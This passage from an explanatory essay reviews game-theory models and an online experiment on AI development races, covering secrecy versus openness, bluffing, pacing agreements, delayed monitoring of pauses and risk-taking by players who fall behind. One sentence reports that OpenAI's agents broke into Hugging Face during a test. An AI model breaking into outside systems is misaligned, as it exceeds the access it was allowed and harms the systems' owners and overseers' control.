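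e^(*mk*) / (e^(*mk*) + e^(*mj*))

This formula counts 100 points of performance as 1. When *m* is zero, the winner is random. As *m* grows, the better-performing racer becomes almost certain to win.

In the paper's main numerical case, capabilities range from 0 to 144 points and racers value success as in the example above. Which condition is riskier changes when *m* is about 6. The table adds the safety level that two equally capable racers would choose if they knew they were equal, which follows from the same equations.

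| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a 10-point lead | Safety level of two level racers | Riskier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 74 | Each knows only its own capability |
| 6 | 65% | 37 | About equal |
| 12 | 77% | 19 | Both capabilities are public |

When luck matters a lot, two level racers gain little by cutting safety, so knowing that they are level does less harm. Weak racers still benefit from learning that they are far behind, because they then have less reason to gamble. When luck matters less, the danger between close rivals matters more. Public knowledge is riskier in this case when *m* is above 6, although the difference disappears again as *m* becomes very large.

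A race may become more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of effort would achieve. By 1942, American and British officials had a much better idea. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a race or in a new field, and secrecy near the end. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may lead racers to take unnecessary risks. A company that boasts of being months from a breakthrough could therefore make the race more dangerous even if its rivals learn nothing about its position.

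Bluffs can do similar damage. In the version without luck, a leader that knows it is 60 points ahead would choose a safety level of 67. If its rival's bluff made it think it was only 20 points ahead, it would choose 22, and the risk of disaster would rise from 33% to 78%.

The paper's historical examples are less convincing than its mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast Sputnik, a public success that set off a race between close rivals, with South Africa's nuclear weapons, which it built in secret without its rivals building their own. They also count the missile gap as a case where hidden capabilities led a racer that thought it was behind to take more risks. But both Soviet secrecy and Khrushchev's public boasts misled the Americans. And building more missiles isn't the same as making each one less safe, which is the choice in the model.

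### When racers can respond to each other

Racers in these models choose their safety level once, so a racer that learns its rival is being careful can't reward that care later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can change speed at any time. The *capability frontier* is the leading firm's capability. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a steady rate. While the frontier is above the threshold, the firms face a *disaster hazard*, a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

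Suppose the threshold rises half as fast as a firm developing at full speed. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 20% and reduces its rival's by about 10%. Each firm's profits then grow by about 10% a year if both race, but by about 5% if both *pace*, meaning that they develop only as fast as the threshold rises.

Pacing together therefore costs each firm 5 percentage points of growth a year. A firm that slows down alone loses 10 points. If the hazard is the same whenever the frontier is above the threshold, there are three regions:

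- **Below 5% a year**, only racing is an equilibrium. Avoiding the danger isn't worth the lost growth, even if both firms slow down.
- **Between 5% and 10%**, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm would rather pace if its rival does, but will race if its rival races.
- **Above 10%**, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing.

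Pacing slows a laboratory less when safety research is faster. If the threshold rose at 90% of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 1% and 2% a year. The speed of safety research is fixed in the model, but real laboratories do some of this research themselves and could choose to spend more on it.

In the middle region, firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. The threat works only if the other firm finds out soon enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a one-year lag before deployment would let a firm race for a year while its rival was still pacing. The racing firm would gain a lead worth six months of full-speed work, and its rival couldn't close it by racing afterwards.

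The longest lag at which pacing still works depends on the hazard. With the numbers above, it is about 10 months at a hazard of 6% a year, two years at 7% and six years at 9%. Firms that fear disaster more can tolerate more secrecy, because cheating would bring the disaster closer. Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before deployment. But racing would still be an equilibrium however short the lag was, so transparency makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

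This part of the model also assumes that an internal AI system creates no danger until the company deploys it. That assumption is too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A secret lead could endanger everyone before the rival had a chance to respond.

### Stopping when nobody is sure the rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with these remarks and studies firms that can stop development for good. In this model, unlike the previous one, only further development creates danger, so once both firms stop, they can safely keep earning from what they have built.

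If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, there is a limit beyond which neither will keep racing. A firm at that limit can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If news of a stop takes too long to arrive, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster. In the paper's numerical example, with time measured in years, disaster arrives after about a year of racing on average, but this equilibrium exists only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average.

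Distrust makes the problem much worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop. The table shows what each plan is worth to a firm, in years of current profit, for three delays.

| Average delay | Stop on an agreed date | Keep racing until news that the rival stopped on that date | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Both race forever |
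|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a three-year delay, waiting for news is so dangerous that firms would rather stop on the agreed date. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because neither firm will stop first. With a one-year delay, firms would rather wait than stop on time. Both would wait for proof and never get it, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a six-month delay, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, because a rational rival would follow soon enough.

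Partly improving monitoring can therefore break an agreement that worked when monitoring was worse. Even with the six-month delay, the model's upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 90%. This bound falls if the firms trust each other more. The modeled firms are extremely distrustful and face a very high risk, so the numbers are a warning about what can happen rather than a forecast for AI companies.

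### What people did when they could see who was ahead

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed how 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs, behaved in a simple race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The winner received 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

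A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser did not face this risk. Every player could see both players' positions, previous choices and accumulated risk.

The table shows what each of two players could expect from a nine-round race, alongside how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

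| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time even when two players who always chose it would lose most of their expected winnings. The 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly in the planned comparison. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gamble didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the earlier results.

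The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis and is fairly weak. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next (for example, a probability of 57% instead of 50%). This association was barely statistically significant in one of the four main models that included race position, and not significant in the other three. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

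The evidence that players responded to their opponents' choices is stronger. In the simpler models, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing it too. This is only an association, since both players' choices also depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

The experiment gives a leader some reason to worry that a rival who learns of its lead will take more risks instead of giving up. But an Unsafe choice gained half a step on a Safe one, so the largest possible gap after five rounds was only 2.5 steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a rival that is hopelessly behind, which is the case where Emery-Xu and colleagues expect public knowledge to help most. It also didn't test whether hiding a lead would be safer. A better test would hide the positions from half of the pairs and compare how often the two groups chose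 Unsafe.

### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree partly because they consider different kinds of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues study the effect of revealing a racer's position. In the two models by Fudenberg and Koh, firms also need to know whether a rival is holding back. An evaluator could, for instance, confirm that a laboratory had kept to an agreed limit without publishing how far ahead it was. This might avoid telling close rivals how close they are, provided they believed the evaluator. But a leader that could profit from secrecy might refuse even this.

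The effect of knowing a rival's progress also depends on how much of the race is left. A threat to resume racing can restrain a rival only if there is still something to race for. If a laboratory expects its next system to decide the race, its choice looks more like the single decision in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, and learning that its rival is equally advanced could make it rush. If both laboratories expect to compete for many more years, each has more reason to protect a working agreement, and seeing the other's progress can help them keep it.

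In the theoretical models a disaster harms every competitor, but in the experiment it harmed only the winner. If a leader's accident would destroy both companies, its rival has a reason to slow down in return for the leader doing the same. If the accident would destroy only the leader, the rival might prefer to let the leader keep rushing and then take over its customers. The rival could still learn that the leader was neglecting safety, but would have little reason to help the leader stop.
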